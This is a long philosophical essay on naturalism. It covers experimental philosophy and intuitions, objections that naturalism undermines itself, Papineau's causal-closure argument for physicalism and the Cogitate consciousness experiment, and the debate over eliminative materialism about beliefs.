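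This is a fair description of much philosophical writing, and it protects philosophers from having to give up a claim whenever a survey finds that many people reject it. But arguments need premises, and someone who argues that Bob lacks knowledge because he was merely lucky is assuming that this kind of luck rules out knowledge. If philosophers accept that assumption because it fits their judgments about cases like Bob's, they are still relying on intuitions. Deutsch can reply that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, in science as well as philosophy, but scientists can often stop at observations that others can repeat.

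### What agreement is evidence for

Suppose that everyone in the world agreed that Bob doesn't know. They could still be wrong, just as the ball would still cost five cents if everyone said ten. We can check the price of the ball by adding up, but we have no comparable check on whether Bob knows. (George Bealer would count only judgments that seem necessarily true as intuitions, but people can be confident that something is necessary and still be mistaken.)

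How much agreement matters depends on what epistemologists are trying to discover. If they want to describe the concept that people express with the word "know", wide agreement about when to apply it is excellent evidence, and experiments are an obvious way to collect it. Kornblith wants to know what knowledge itself is, so for him agreement about Bob could only be a starting point.

Experiments are therefore good for testing one assumption behind the armchair method, that other people share a philosopher's intuitions. Philosophers could not have found out by reflection that this assumption was largely right about Gettier cases and largely wrong about the "Gödel" case.

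Experimental philosophers also hope to explain why people have the intuitions they do. In 2007 Nichols and Knobe described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Most people said that nobody there could be fully morally responsible for anything. But most people who read about a man in that universe killing his wife and children said that he was fully responsible. If psychologists found that one of these answers came from a misunderstanding of the story, philosophers would have a reason to discount it. A finding that people blame the killer because they are angry would not settle whether anger distorts their judgment or helps them see that he is responsible.

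## Whether the thesis undermines itself

Experiments can show whether other people share a philosopher's intuitions, but no experiment has shown that philosophy is continuous with science. Some opponents conclude that naturalists fail by their own standards, regardless of how well their methods work in particular cases. They give at least four arguments for this, and a good reply to one may not answer another.

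### Is naturalism a scientific finding?

The simplest argument is aimed at the claim that all knowledge is scientific:

1. People know something only if a science has established it.
2. No science has established premise 1.
3. So if premise 1 is true, nobody knows that it is.

(Critics also accuse philosophers who deny that there are beliefs of refuting themselves, but that is a separate charge.)

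George Bealer gave a more elaborate version in his half of *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (Bealer and Strawson 1992). He attributed three principles to Quine: experience is our only basic evidence, a theory is justified if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains this evidence, and the natural sciences and the mathematics they need make up that overall theory. Bealer argued that the most economical formulation of the natural sciences would not contain words like "justified" or "evidence". It would therefore not contain Quine's three principles, so they would be unjustified by Quine's own standard. Quine could try to define "justified" in terms of behaviour and physiology. But he would then have to show that the new term adequately replaces the old one, and he had rejected the notions of meaning and definition he would need to do so.

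This is a serious problem for Quine, but *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)*, a 2007 Harvard seminar handout, points out that it does not seem to affect empiricists who do not share his doubts about meaning.

Naturalists can also reply that their view is a very general hypothesis about inquiry, and that the history of inquiry supports it. People have consulted oracles, scriptures and their own reason about how the world works, and careful testing has done better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine thought that even the claim that scientific methods are the best way to find out about the world must rest on science, and he accepted the circularity. But the history shows only that scientific methods are better than the known alternatives, not that there is no other way to know anything.

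In 2002 Michael Rea, a critic of naturalism, suggested that it is better understood as a research programme than as a thesis. On this account, naturalists are disposed to treat the methods of science, and nothing else, as basic sources of evidence. A disposition is neither true nor false, so it cannot refute itself. Geert Keil also calls naturalism a programme in his chapter of *The Routledge Companion to Twentieth Century Philosophy* (edited by Moran, 2008), but he adds that a programme still needs a definite content if anyone is to assess it. Rea's version also leaves naturalists without grounds for saying that people with a different programme are mistaken, because nobody can adopt a programme on the basis of evidence if the programme determines what counts as evidence.

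The argument therefore refutes the claim that all knowledge comes from the recognised sciences, but not the claim that philosophy is continuous with science, which requires only that philosophers support their views in the way scientists do. Naturalists can defend the second claim by examining how philosophers conduct their disputes.

### What science taught Quine

Quine often wrote as if scientists had established his philosophical views. Keil (2003), in *Science Itself Teaches*, traced that phrase and its variants through Quine's writings and asked which science had established those views. In 1974, for example, Quine wrote that "science itself teaches that there is no clairvoyance", and that information about external objects reaches us only through our sense organs. Physiologists can explain how eyes and ears work, and psychologists can report that they have found no good evidence of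 clairvoyance. But empiricism is also a view about what counts as evidence, and Keil denies that any empirical finding could establish that view.

Quine also said that, as an outcome of physics, physical objects had given way to sets of numerical coordinates. Keil shows that Quine's real argument was about economy. Each object occupies its own region of space and time, so a theory that already includes the regions can do without the objects. Physicists may well like economical theories, but they did not discover that objects are regions.

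Part of the explanation is that Quine used "science" for our whole theory of the world, including common sense, so that even the question of when a meeting starts is scientific. It is easy to agree that philosophy belongs to science in this sense, but the claim is then not very informative. When Quine used the word more strictly, he defined science by its testable predictions. Yet he gave philosophers the job of clarifying basic concepts and analysing scientific method, which produces no predictions of its own. Keil compares this work to mathematics, which helps scientists derive predictions without adding any.

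Quine did not follow his own advice to settle for psychology either. He speculated about what behaviourist psychologists might discover about language learning and made little use of their existing findings.

Keil argues convincingly that Quine's doctrines owe little to particular scientific results. Quine could answer that weighing theories for economy is part of scientific method. Keil's criticism applies much less to later naturalists. Kornblith would have to rethink his theory if ethologists stopped attributing knowledge to animals, and experimental philosophers changed their minds about Gettier cases when new data came in.

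### Using science to defend science

The charge of circularity concerns scepticism, the view that we know nothing about the world around us:

1. Sceptics doubt all our beliefs about the external world.
2. Nobody can answer a doubt by relying on beliefs that the doubt covers.
3. Scientific findings are beliefs about the external world.
4. So naturalists cannot use scientific findings to answer sceptics.

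Edmund Husserl made a similar complaint in 1911 about experimental psychologists, who assumed that experience gives us knowledge and so could not explain how it does. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, illustrates the difficulty with a man confined to a room with television screens. Stroud thinks the man knows nothing about the world outside if he has no independent information about where the pictures come from. Quine seems to put everyone in that position. He treated physical objects as a hypothesis we use to make sense of the stimulation of our sense organs, much as physicists use molecules to explain the behaviour of ordinary things. A psychologist could compare the man's screens with the street outside, but nobody can step outside human experience to make the same comparison for everyone.

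Quine answered with Neurath's comparison of our beliefs to a boat at sea, whose sailors can replace any plank while standing on the others, but not all the planks at once. On this view, we can check any belief by relying on others, but we cannot meet a sceptic's demand to check all our beliefs together without relying on any of them.

Quine added that sceptical doubts themselves arise from science. A straight stick looks bent in water, and we call this an illusion only because we know something about sticks. If sceptics may use such knowledge to raise doubts, we may use it to answer them. According to *Escape from the Humean Predicament*, Quine concluded that the sceptic is "overreacting". Keil replies that we need only common sense to recognise illusions, and that knowing our senses sometimes mislead us falls far short of doubting everything we perceive. Quine also accepted that sceptics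 may assume scientific beliefs just for the sake of argument, to show that science undermines itself.

We can investigate whether science undermines itself, and the result is not a foregone conclusion. If we ask a fortune-teller whether fortune-tellers are reliable, we learn nothing, because she would say yes in any case. Bealer makes the same point with "visualism", an invented rule that only visual experience counts as evidence. A theory built on this rule might be justified by its own standard while its rivals were not, but that would be no reason to accept it. Scientific checks on our abilities are different because they can show that those abilities are unreliable. People used their eyes to discover that each eye has a blind spot, and psychologists used their own reasoning to discover common errors in reasoning. Scientists might have found that our senses were useless, in which case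 they would have had to distrust their own observations.

Alvin Plantinga argues that naturalism undermines itself, because if God did not guide evolution, our beliefs are unlikely to be mostly true, including our belief in evolution. (Plantinga uses "naturalism" to mean that there is no God, but most naturalists in the sense used here also believe that evolution is unguided.) Kornblith's account of animal knowledge suggests a reply, since natural selection favours creatures that can recognise predators. This reply works less well for beliefs about quarks, which never helped our ancestors survive. For those beliefs we depend on instruments, repeated experiments and rival researchers, which can expose mistakes that our natural abilities miss.

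None of this would persuade someone who doubts everything at once, so the charge of circularity succeeds to that extent. But Quine had given up on proving that science is sound, and he thought worries about circularity had "little point" without that aim. The charge would favour traditional philosophy only if traditional philosophers could answer the sceptic without arguing in a circle themselves, and none of their answers has won general acceptance.

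### Standards that experience may not supply

A naturalist who ignores the sceptic still has to explain how scientists choose between theories:

1. Several theories can fit the same observations, so scientists also need standards such as simplicity.
2. Experience cannot justify these standards, because every argument from experience to a theory relies on them.
3. Scientists are justified in using them.
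4. So some of their justification is a priori.

Laurence BonJour gave an argument of this kind in 1998, which Casullo (2000) sets out and criticises in *The Coherence of Empiricism*. BonJour asks why we should think a simpler theory is more likely to be true. If empiricists give an a priori reason, they abandon empiricism, and if they give an empirical one, they assume what they are trying to prove.

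Bealer adds that empiricists rely on intuition from the start, when they decide what counts as an observation or an explanation. If these intuitions are unreliable, so is any theory built on them, and further theorising cannot correct the errors. If they are reliable, then our intuition that intuitions are evidence should be reliable for the same reason, but empiricists deny that intuitions are evidence.

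The second half of this dilemma is weak, because people can be good at one kind of judgment and bad at another. We get plenty of practice at telling observations from guesses, and the world often corrects us. The first half assumes that inquirers cannot revise their starting points as they learn more. *Bursting Bealer's Bubble* (2004) makes a similar complaint, that Bealer begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism, the view that knowledge rests on basic beliefs that other beliefs do not support.

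Naturalists reply to both arguments that scientists revise their standards based on how well they have worked. Many seventeenth-century physicists thought that one body could move another only by contact, and objected to Newton's gravity for that reason. The success of Newton's theory eventually persuaded physicists to drop the requirement. Doctors used to trust their own impressions of whether a treatment worked. When they learned how much expectations affect those impressions, they began running trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows who has received the drug. According to *Conceptual and Doctrinal Projects in Naturalized Epistemology*, Philip Kitcher wants epistemologists to study the history of science to learn how well our standards have worked, and expects that some of our a priori standards may get in the way of our aims.

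Quine even allowed that extraordinary evidence could lead scientists to accept telepathy as a source of information. Keil objects that nobody could accept such evidence without first changing their view of what evidence is. But suppose someone in a sealed room correctly named thousands of hidden cards. Experimenters could check the answers by looking at the cards, so ordinary evidence could lead them to accept a new kind of evidence.

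BonJour also objects that if the standards are open to revision too, people can always protect a favourite belief by changing the standards instead. Casullo answers that rationalists have the same problem. BonJour admits that rational insight, his source of a priori justification, is fallible, so he too needs standards for correcting it, and those standards rest on more insight. When critics ask BonJour for a reason to trust rational insight, he replies that it is a good reason for belief in its own right. Empiricists can likewise say that belonging to a simple and coherent system of beliefs is in itself a good reason to accept a belief.

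Casullo thinks rationalists would do better to look for empirical evidence that rational insight is reliable. Bealer does offer something like a track record. He thinks our intuitions are largely consistent, largely shared by other people, and seldom contradicted by observation, whereas tea-leaf readings conflict with one another and with what we observe. The last point is weak evidence of reliability because, as Bealer himself says, intuitions and observations are mostly about different things, so observation would seldom contradict our intuitions even if they were unreliable.

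The reply from track records works for any particular standard, but not for all of them together, because learning from a record already assumes that past success is a guide to the future. Opponents are right that experience alone does not justify that assumption. But physicists and doctors rely on it as much as philosophers do, so it doesn't give philosophers a method of their own. The objection is a problem for strict empiricism rather than for the continuity of philosophy with science.

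### Philosophy's poor record

The most awkward argument for naturalists comes from one of their own. Kornblith, in *Naturalism and the Intellectual Legitimacy of Philosophy*, points out that scientists tend to resolve their disagreements as evidence accumulates, and that their later theories predict and explain more than earlier ones. This is his main reason for believing that current scientific theories are at least approximately true. Philosophers, by contrast, still disagree about whether the consequences of an action are all that matter morally, and about whether free will is compatible with determinism. The argument threatens naturalism too:

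1. We have good reason to believe the theories in a field only if the field has a record of resolving its disagreements.
2. Philosophy has no such record.
3. So we have no good reason to believe philosophical theories.
4. Naturalism is a philosophical theory.
5. So we have no good reason to believe naturalism.

Many philosophers tell stories of philosophical progress, but these usually end with the triumph of their own views. Kornblith admits that he sometimes tells himself one that ends with naturalism. He sees the number of conflicting stories as a symptom of the problem, since physicists do not have rival histories of physics that lead to completely different theories.

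His solution is to reject premise 2 for philosophers who start from well-established science and work out what it presupposes. Jerry Fodor, for instance, argued in 1975 that psychologists explain thinking as a kind of computation, that computation needs symbols, and that people must therefore think in an inner language. Putnam used the history of physics to argue against descriptivism, the theory that Kripke attacked with his "Gödel" case. Newton held that mass does not depend on velocity, and Einstein held that it does. If each man's description fixed what he meant by "mass", they were talking about different things, so they did not disagree. Putnam thought this made nonsense of the history of science. Kornblith sees his own work on animal knowledge as another example, and believes that such theories inherit the good standing of the science behind them.

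Critics may say that this leaves philosophy hostage to changes in science. Kornblith prefers to say "hostage to the facts", and considers it an advantage. He answers the complaint that it is no longer philosophy by saying that philosophers kept their subject apart from the sciences only for a fairly short period. He cites the historian Martin Kusch, who traced part of the demand for separation to competition between philosophers and experimental psychologists for the same few professorships in German universities around 1900. Kornblith leaves open how many areas of philosophy can use his strategy, though he is hopeful about ethics and even mathematics.

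A philosophical theory inherits the standing of a science only if it follows from that science, and philosophers disagree about that too. One of Kornblith's examples is Tyler Burge, who argued in 1986 that David Marr's theory of vision presupposes that what a perception represents depends partly on the perceiver's surroundings. Three years later, Gabriel Segal argued that it doesn't presuppose this. Both started from the same respected theory, so its success gives us no reason to believe one over the other. Kornblith shows that many philosophers use his strategy, but to reject premise 2 he would also need to show that they come to agree more often than philosophers who don't use it.

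## How a thought can move an arm

Kornblith wants philosophers to start from a successful science and work out what it presupposes. David Papineau thinks most philosophers can keep working as they do now, because armchair argument about imaginary cases is already continuous with science. His argument that thoughts must be physical is a good test of this view, because it is four lines long and one of those lines took three centuries of science to support.

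### Tangled beliefs

In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) argues that many philosophical problems arise from conflicts among things we have empirical reason to believe. In the case of free will, people seem to choose what they do, but there is also good evidence that their bodies obey the same laws as everything else. Another experiment seldom helps with such a problem. Philosophers have to untangle the ideas involved, and they often end up rejecting an assumption they had not noticed making.

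In *The poverty of analysis* (2009; in Portuguese as *A pobreza da análise*, 2018), Papineau claims that philosophical theories are synthetic and a posteriori, and mainly concern the actual world rather than what is necessary or possible. A philosopher who asks whether knowledge is justified true belief is like a chemist who asks whether water is H2O. If water is H2O, it is necessarily H2O, but chemists want to know about the water in this world.

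Papineau calls armchair work a posteriori, which may seem odd, but he argues that scientists also choose between theories without a decisive observation. They preferred Copernicus's theory to Ptolemy's because it fitted better with their general understanding of how the world works, and philosophers can compare theories of persisting objects in the same way. A critic could object that almost any argument would then count as empirical. Papineau's fallback is that even if such choices are not really a posteriori, philosophers make them on the same grounds as scientists, which would be enough for naturalism.

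On this account, thought experiments are useful even when the intuitions behind them are wrong. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if the Earth moved, a stone dropped from a tower would be left behind as it fell. Galileo had to formulate a principle of inertia to explain why it wouldn't. Papineau thinks intuitions are rules of thumb we get from our genes or upbringing. They work well enough in everyday life, but philosophers need to check them against everything else we know.

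Papineau sees little use for definitions. Everyone can agree that if something inhabits conscious beings and survives death, it is a soul. As he points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism, this definition gives people who don't believe in souls nothing to investigate. Only the claim that souls exist raises a philosophical question, and that claim is synthetic.

### The causal argument

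Suppose you decide to hail a taxi and your arm goes up. The argument that your decision was physical runs as follows:

1. Mental events have physical effects, such as the movements of arms.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so far as it has a cause.
3. The physical effects of mental events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So mental events that have physical effects are themselves physical.

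Premise 2, the causal closure of the physical, implies that some physical event, presumably in your brain, was enough to raise your arm. If your decision was separate from that event and also raised your arm, the movement had two sufficient causes, like the death of a man struck by two fatal bullets at once. This can happen occasionally, but it would be very strange if it happened whenever anyone acted. So your decision was not separate from what happened in your brain.

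Anyone who thinks that the mind is not physical has to reject one of the premises:

| Position | Premise rejected | What raised your arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dualist interaction | 2 | A non-physical decision, without which the physical causes were not enough |
| Epiphenomenalism | 1 | The brain event alone |
| Overdetermination | 3 | The brain event and the decision, each of which was enough |

Epiphenomenalism implies that experiences don't influence what anyone says, including epiphenomenalists' own claims to have experiences. Overdetermination makes every action a coincidence, like two bullets striking at once, unless some law keeps the two causes in step. Russellian monists try to avoid these problems while accepting all three premises. They hold that physicists describe only what matter does, and that consciousness belongs to what matter is in itself. Philosophers disagree about whether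 this is a form of physicalism.

Physicalists also disagree about how closely thoughts and brain states must be connected. A creature with a very different brain could presumably think about the square root of two, so many physicalists say only that each thought consists in some physical state or other. Jaegwon Kim objected that this still leaves two causes, the thought and the brain state. The usual reply is that they are not independent causes, because once the brain state exists, nothing more is needed for the thought.

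### How closure became credible

People have always known that decisions move arms, and premise 3 needs no experimental support. But for most of the modern period, scientists had no good reason to believe premise 2.

Descartes held that the total amount of motion in the world stays the same, and he measured it by size and speed, ignoring direction. According to Leibniz, Descartes thought this left room for the mind to steer particles in the body without adding any motion. Leibniz objected that direction is conserved too, so a mind could not steer anything without breaking the laws of physics. He proposed that God had arranged for minds and bodies to stay coordinated without affecting each other, rather than concluding that minds are physical.

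Newton's physics made interaction between mind and body respectable again, because it allowed forces as well as impacts and did not limit the number of kinds of force. His early followers could therefore posit mental forces, and nothing in the theory ruled out such a force arising spontaneously.

In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physician and physicist, set out the conservation of energy. The principle allowed for mental forces, since a mental force could store energy and release it, as a spring does. But such a force had to obey strict laws, because a force that came and went spontaneously could create energy from nothing. Many people at the time saw that this was a problem for free will.

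Physiologists supplied the remaining evidence in the twentieth century. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse in squid by the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the cell's membrane. In *The Rise of Physicalism*, Papineau (2001) drew two arguments from this history. The first is that forces that once seemed special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical forces, so a mental force would probably turn out to be one too. The second is that physiologists who studied nerve cells in detail should have seen some sign of a separate mental force if it existed, but they haven't.

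The familiar arguments for physicalism appeared soon afterwards, from Herbert Feigl's in 1958 to Donald Davidson's in 1970. David Lewis argued in 1966 that mental states are physical because we identify them by their typical causes and effects, and physical states have those causes and effects. Someone in 1800 could have replied that a mental force, rather than a physical state, had those causes and effects.

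The Brains Blog's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* describes this history as quick and occasionally speculative, and philosophers in the 1950s had other reasons to change their minds, such as dissatisfaction with behaviourism. The timing is therefore only modest evidence about what persuaded them. But whatever persuaded them, the argument needs premise 2, which nobody could have established without empirical evidence.

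### Is closure established?

Papineau thinks a century of research has established closure "by any normal inductive standards". Gibb replies in *Physical Determinability* that closure doesn't follow even if energy is conserved and there is no special mental energy. Papineau also has to assume that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some, and that a non-physical mind could affect a body only by changing the amount or distribution of its energy or momentum.

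Dualists have rejected both assumptions. In 1925 C. D. Broad suggested that the mind prompts transfers of energy between physical events without contributing any. E. J. Lowe thought that a decision explains why many separate chains of neural events converge on one movement, without acting on any of them. Gibb proposes that mental events are "double preventers", events that prevent something that would have prevented the movement. Similarly, someone who shuts a dog indoors lets the postman reach the door without pushing him there. Shutting in a dog takes energy, but Gibb thinks a mental event can prevent something without using any.

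Gibb is right that the conservation laws do not entail closure, so the case for closure depends more on evidence from physiology. If a decision prevented a brain event that would otherwise have happened, some neurons would presumably behave in ways their physical circumstances would not lead us to expect. Physiologists have found no sign of this, but they have studied single cells much more closely than whole brains, and nobody has traced all the causes of even one deliberate movement. Closure is a well-supported generalisation, but new evidence could still overturn it.

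*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* questions whether closure should mention causes at all, noting a view that goes back to Bertrand Russell, on which there is no causation in fundamental physics. Everyday examples raise a related problem. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red. If we show it a crimson tile, it seems to peck because the tile is red rather than because it is crimson. Similarly, you would have waved at the taxi even if your desire for one had consisted in a slightly different brain state, so perhaps the desire, rather than the brain state, caused the wave. But then the wave had no physical cause of the kind premise 2 requires.

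Papineau answers by restating closure in terms of laws, as the claim that earlier physical conditions fix every physical event, or at least its chances. Including chances also covers quantum mechanics. Even if some brain events are random, an independent mind could make a difference only by changing their chances, which the physical conditions have already fixed.

### Why the conclusion is hard to believe

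When chemists tell us that salt is sodium chloride, we don't ask why sodium chloride comes with salt. But people who hear that pain is the firing of certain neurons usually want to know why that firing feels painful, or feels like anything at all. In 1983 Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap.

The most common explanation of the gap between brain states and pain is that nobody could derive their identity from physics. Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out which substance is white, forms crystals and dissolves in water, but not which brain state hurts, because we think of pain in terms of how it feels. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, agrees that we can't derive the identity but denies that this creates the gap. We can't derive from physics that Cary Grant was Archie Leach either, and nobody is puzzled by that. He thinks there is a gap because everyone,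 including himself, finds it almost impossible to believe that a pain and a brain state are the same thing. People who think of them as two things naturally ask why they go together.

Papineau thinks this conviction does not come from evidence, and that the evidence is in fact against it. The problem of consciousness fits his 1993 account badly, because one side of the conflict is a belief we hold without empirical support. The problem fits better with his later view that intuitions are rules of thumb that may be wrong.

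David Chalmers gives the conviction more weight. He argues that because we can conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experiences, zombies are possible, and so consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Papineau answers that we can conceive of many things that aren't possible. Evidence for closure doesn't settle this disagreement, because a philosopher who believes that zombies are possible can accept closure and become an epiphenomenalist. Papineau then has to argue that epiphenomenalism is implausible, which is an armchair argument, though scientists use that kind of argument too.

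### The liar paradox

If the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true, then things are as it says, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it says, so it is true.

Nobody expects new data to resolve the paradox of the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." Philosophers instead look for the faulty assumption. Some deny that a sentence can refer to its own truth in this way, while Graham Priest accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false. It is hard to see how experience supports the conflicting assumptions. The puzzle about how a thought can move an arm would disappear if physiologists discovered a mental force, but no comparable discovery would remove the liar paradox, which would arise in any world where people could talk about their own sentences.

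Papineau admits that claims about logic, mathematics, necessity and value are harder cases. He believes his account mostly covers them too, but he defends it only for fields such as metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. He could borrow Quine's view that experience supports logic as part of our whole theory of the world, but he would then have to answer the objections to that view.

### What new data did and did not decide

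Papineau's claim that new data seldom resolve philosophical problems can be compared with a large experiment reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), published in *Nature*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues in the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories whose supporters had agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure.

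According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and it probably depends mainly on the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected data from 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 102, and used electrodes already implanted in the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. Participants looked for particular targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

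The first question was where the brain carries information about what a person sees. Using the implanted electrodes, the researchers could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the cortex and about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity. Both theories passed that part of the test. But the researchers could not tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was turned, although the participants could see it. This is hard to reconcile with workspace theory, according to which the prefrontal cortex helps broadcast everything we are conscious of.

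The second question was how an experience lasts. Of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image was shown, as integrated information theory predicts. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the main analysis.

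The third question was how brain areas communicate. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex, but the researchers found only brief connections. They had few electrodes in the early visual areas, so they may have missed lasting synchrony. The measure chosen in advance did not support workspace theory either, but with a second, exploratory measure the researchers did find the brief links with the prefrontal cortex that the theory predicts.

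Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and pointed out that supporters of either theory could keep its mathematical or computational core and change their minds about which parts of the brain are involved. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in mice and non-human primates.

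Chalmers co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and he and Papineau could accept every result in it. The experiment was about which brain activity accompanies which experiences, and dualists and physicalists agree that some brain activity accompanies experience. Evidence about nerve cells had more effect on their dispute because it concerned what makes bodies move. The new experiment could have had a similar effect if it had revealed brain activity without sufficient physical causes, but the researchers did not design it to look for such activity.

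## Whether beliefs exist and whether brains think

Papineau's argument that thoughts are physical assumes that thoughts exist. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who turned to neuroscience, doubt that beliefs and desires exist. They suspect that neuroscientists will one day do without them, and would let science overrule our everyday talk about the mind. Peter Hacker, a British follower of Ludwig Wittgenstein, thinks no neuroscientist could discover that there are no beliefs or desires. He judges what neuroscientists write about the brain against everyday talk about the mind, and thinks much of it makes no sense.

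### Beliefs as part of a theory

Descartes doubted almost everything he could, but he was sure about the contents of his own mind. Eliminative materialists go further, holding that some or all of the mental states we ordinarily talk about do not exist (*Eliminative Materialism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

*Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland 1981), the classic case for this view, begins with truisms. If a woman fears that it will rain, she wants it not to rain. If she hopes that her train is on time and finds out that it is, she is pleased. Churchland takes such truisms to be the laws of a theory, folk psychology, which we all use to explain and predict what people do. He points out that they have the same form as laws of physics. For any m and f, a body of mass m accelerates at f/m under a force f. Similarly, for any statements p and q, someone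 who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q, unless she is confused or distracted.

If our everyday understanding of the mind is a theory, we know about other people's minds in the way physicists know about molecules, because the theory explains what we observe. We also rely on it when we look inward. People once thought they could simply see a sphere of stars turning above them, and Churchland suggests that our certainty that we have beliefs may be just as misplaced.

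Churchland finds three faults with folk psychology. It leaves much unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, how we see depth, and how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and its scope has shrunk, since people no longer explain storms by the anger of the wind. It also doesn't fit with the rest of science, because physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience form a single account of human beings in which nobody has found a place for beliefs. He concludes only that we should take elimination seriously.

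The first two complaints are weaker than they seem. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory of why people act as they do need not explain sleep or depth perception, and that psychologists have improved on everyday notions of belief and desire. The third complaint is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on what folk psychology is meant to explain.

### From temperature to caloric

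When scientists replace a theory, they sometimes keep the things it described and sometimes conclude that those things never existed. In *Neurophilosophy* (1986), the book that gave the field its name, Patricia Churchland treated these outcomes as the ends of a scale.

| Older notion | What scientists found | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Average energy of motion of its molecules | Kept almost unchanged |
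| Gene, as a unit of heredity | Stretches of DNA, some of them overlapping or in pieces | Kept, with large corrections |
| Caloric, a fluid that makes things hot | Motion of molecules | Dropped |

Temperature is a case of smooth reduction, because physicists can derive the old gas laws from the newer molecular theory. In a hotter gas the molecules move faster and hit the walls of the container harder, which is why the pressure rises. Caloric, by contrast, was supposed to be a fluid whose particles repelled one another, which explained why hot things expand. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept working, although no piece of metal could contain an endless supply of fluid. Nothing in the later theory resembles such a fluid, so physicists concluded that caloric does not exist.

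Functionalists think that beliefs are safe from elimination. They define a belief by what causes it and what it causes, so the brain states involved can differ from one person to another. Churchland answers with a story about alchemists, who explained the shine of metals by a spirit called mercury. A stubborn alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as whatever state makes a substance reflect light and melt when heated. Chemists could not then have refuted him by examining what metals are made of, but alchemy would have been no better a theory. A functional definition can therefore protect a bad theory, and whether folk psychology is one depends on how well it works.

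### Can anyone do without beliefs?

Jerry Fodor thought that commonsense psychology works extremely well. In his 1987 example, a stranger telephones him in New York and invites him to lecture in Arizona the following Tuesday. Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger now knows where Fodor will be several days later, which no physicist could have predicted from the state of Fodor's body.

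The Churchlands can reply that false theories also make good predictions. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, to work out the greatest possible efficiency of a steam engine, and his result still stands. But physicists can explain why Carnot succeeded. His result depended on heat passing from hot things to cold ones, which it does even though it is not a fluid. Eliminativists need a similar explanation of why the stranger finds Fodor at the airport. Presumably something in Fodor lasted from the telephone call until Tuesday and got him onto the plane, and it would be natural to call that his intention to go.

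Other critics deny that folk psychology is a theory at all. Suppose two men reach the airport half an hour late. One man's flight left on time, and the other's left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says the second man will be more upset. Alvin Goldman, who used this example, thought people imagine themselves in each man's place rather than consult a law about missed flights. If we understand people by simulating them, we are not relying on a theory that could turn out to be false.

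Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied in 1992 that a simulation should reproduce people's quirks as well as their reasoning. Yet hardly anyone foresees the shoppers' preference for products on the right, which Kornblith used against reflection. Even if Goldman is right, someone who imagines being late still concludes that the man thought he could catch his plane, and that conclusion could be false. Simulation therefore weakens the Churchlands' argument but does not establish that beliefs exist.

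In *Saving Belief* (1987), Lynne Rudder Baker argued that eliminativists undermine their own position. Asserting something normally expresses a belief, so if there are no beliefs, it is hard to see how anyone could assert that there are none. Paul Churchland had already answered a similar argument with a parody he credits to Patricia Churchland. In it, a seventeenth-century critic tells a man who denies that vital spirit exists that if he is right, he has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words mean nothing. The critic assumes that only vital spirit can make a man alive, which is the point in dispute.

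The parody works against the short version of Baker's argument, but not against her longer objection. We distinguish an honest mistake from a lie by asking what the speaker believed, and eliminativists don't yet have another way to do this. They need one, but lacking it doesn't mean they contradict themselves.

Stich was once sympathetic to elimination but later noticed a gap in the argument for it. Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. People were also badly wrong about stars, and stars exist. Beliefs might be like stars, or they might be like caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, which doesn't exist. The answer depends partly on how words refer to things. If "belief" refers to whatever fits our everyday theory, and nothing does, there are no beliefs. If it refers to whatever people have been talking about, there may be beliefs that are very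 different from what we supposed. Kripke's "Gödel" case raised the same choice for names, and ordinary speakers were divided about it. We could not decide which account of reference to use by learning more about the brain.

### What neuroscientists have found since

Eliminativism about beliefs has always been more a conjecture than a doctrine. William Lycan notes that nobody accepts it without qualification, although the Churchlands and, at times, Stich have thought it probably true. Neurophilosophy has won more acceptance, and many philosophers of mind now follow neuroscience closely without expecting it to show that beliefs don't exist.

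Scientists have since partly explained some of the mysteries on Churchland's list. In 1995 Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed that fielders catch fly balls by running so that the ball seems to rise in a straight line. A fielder who does this will reach the ball without a belief about where it will land. This is a small success for explanations without beliefs, though few people had explained catching in terms of beliefs.

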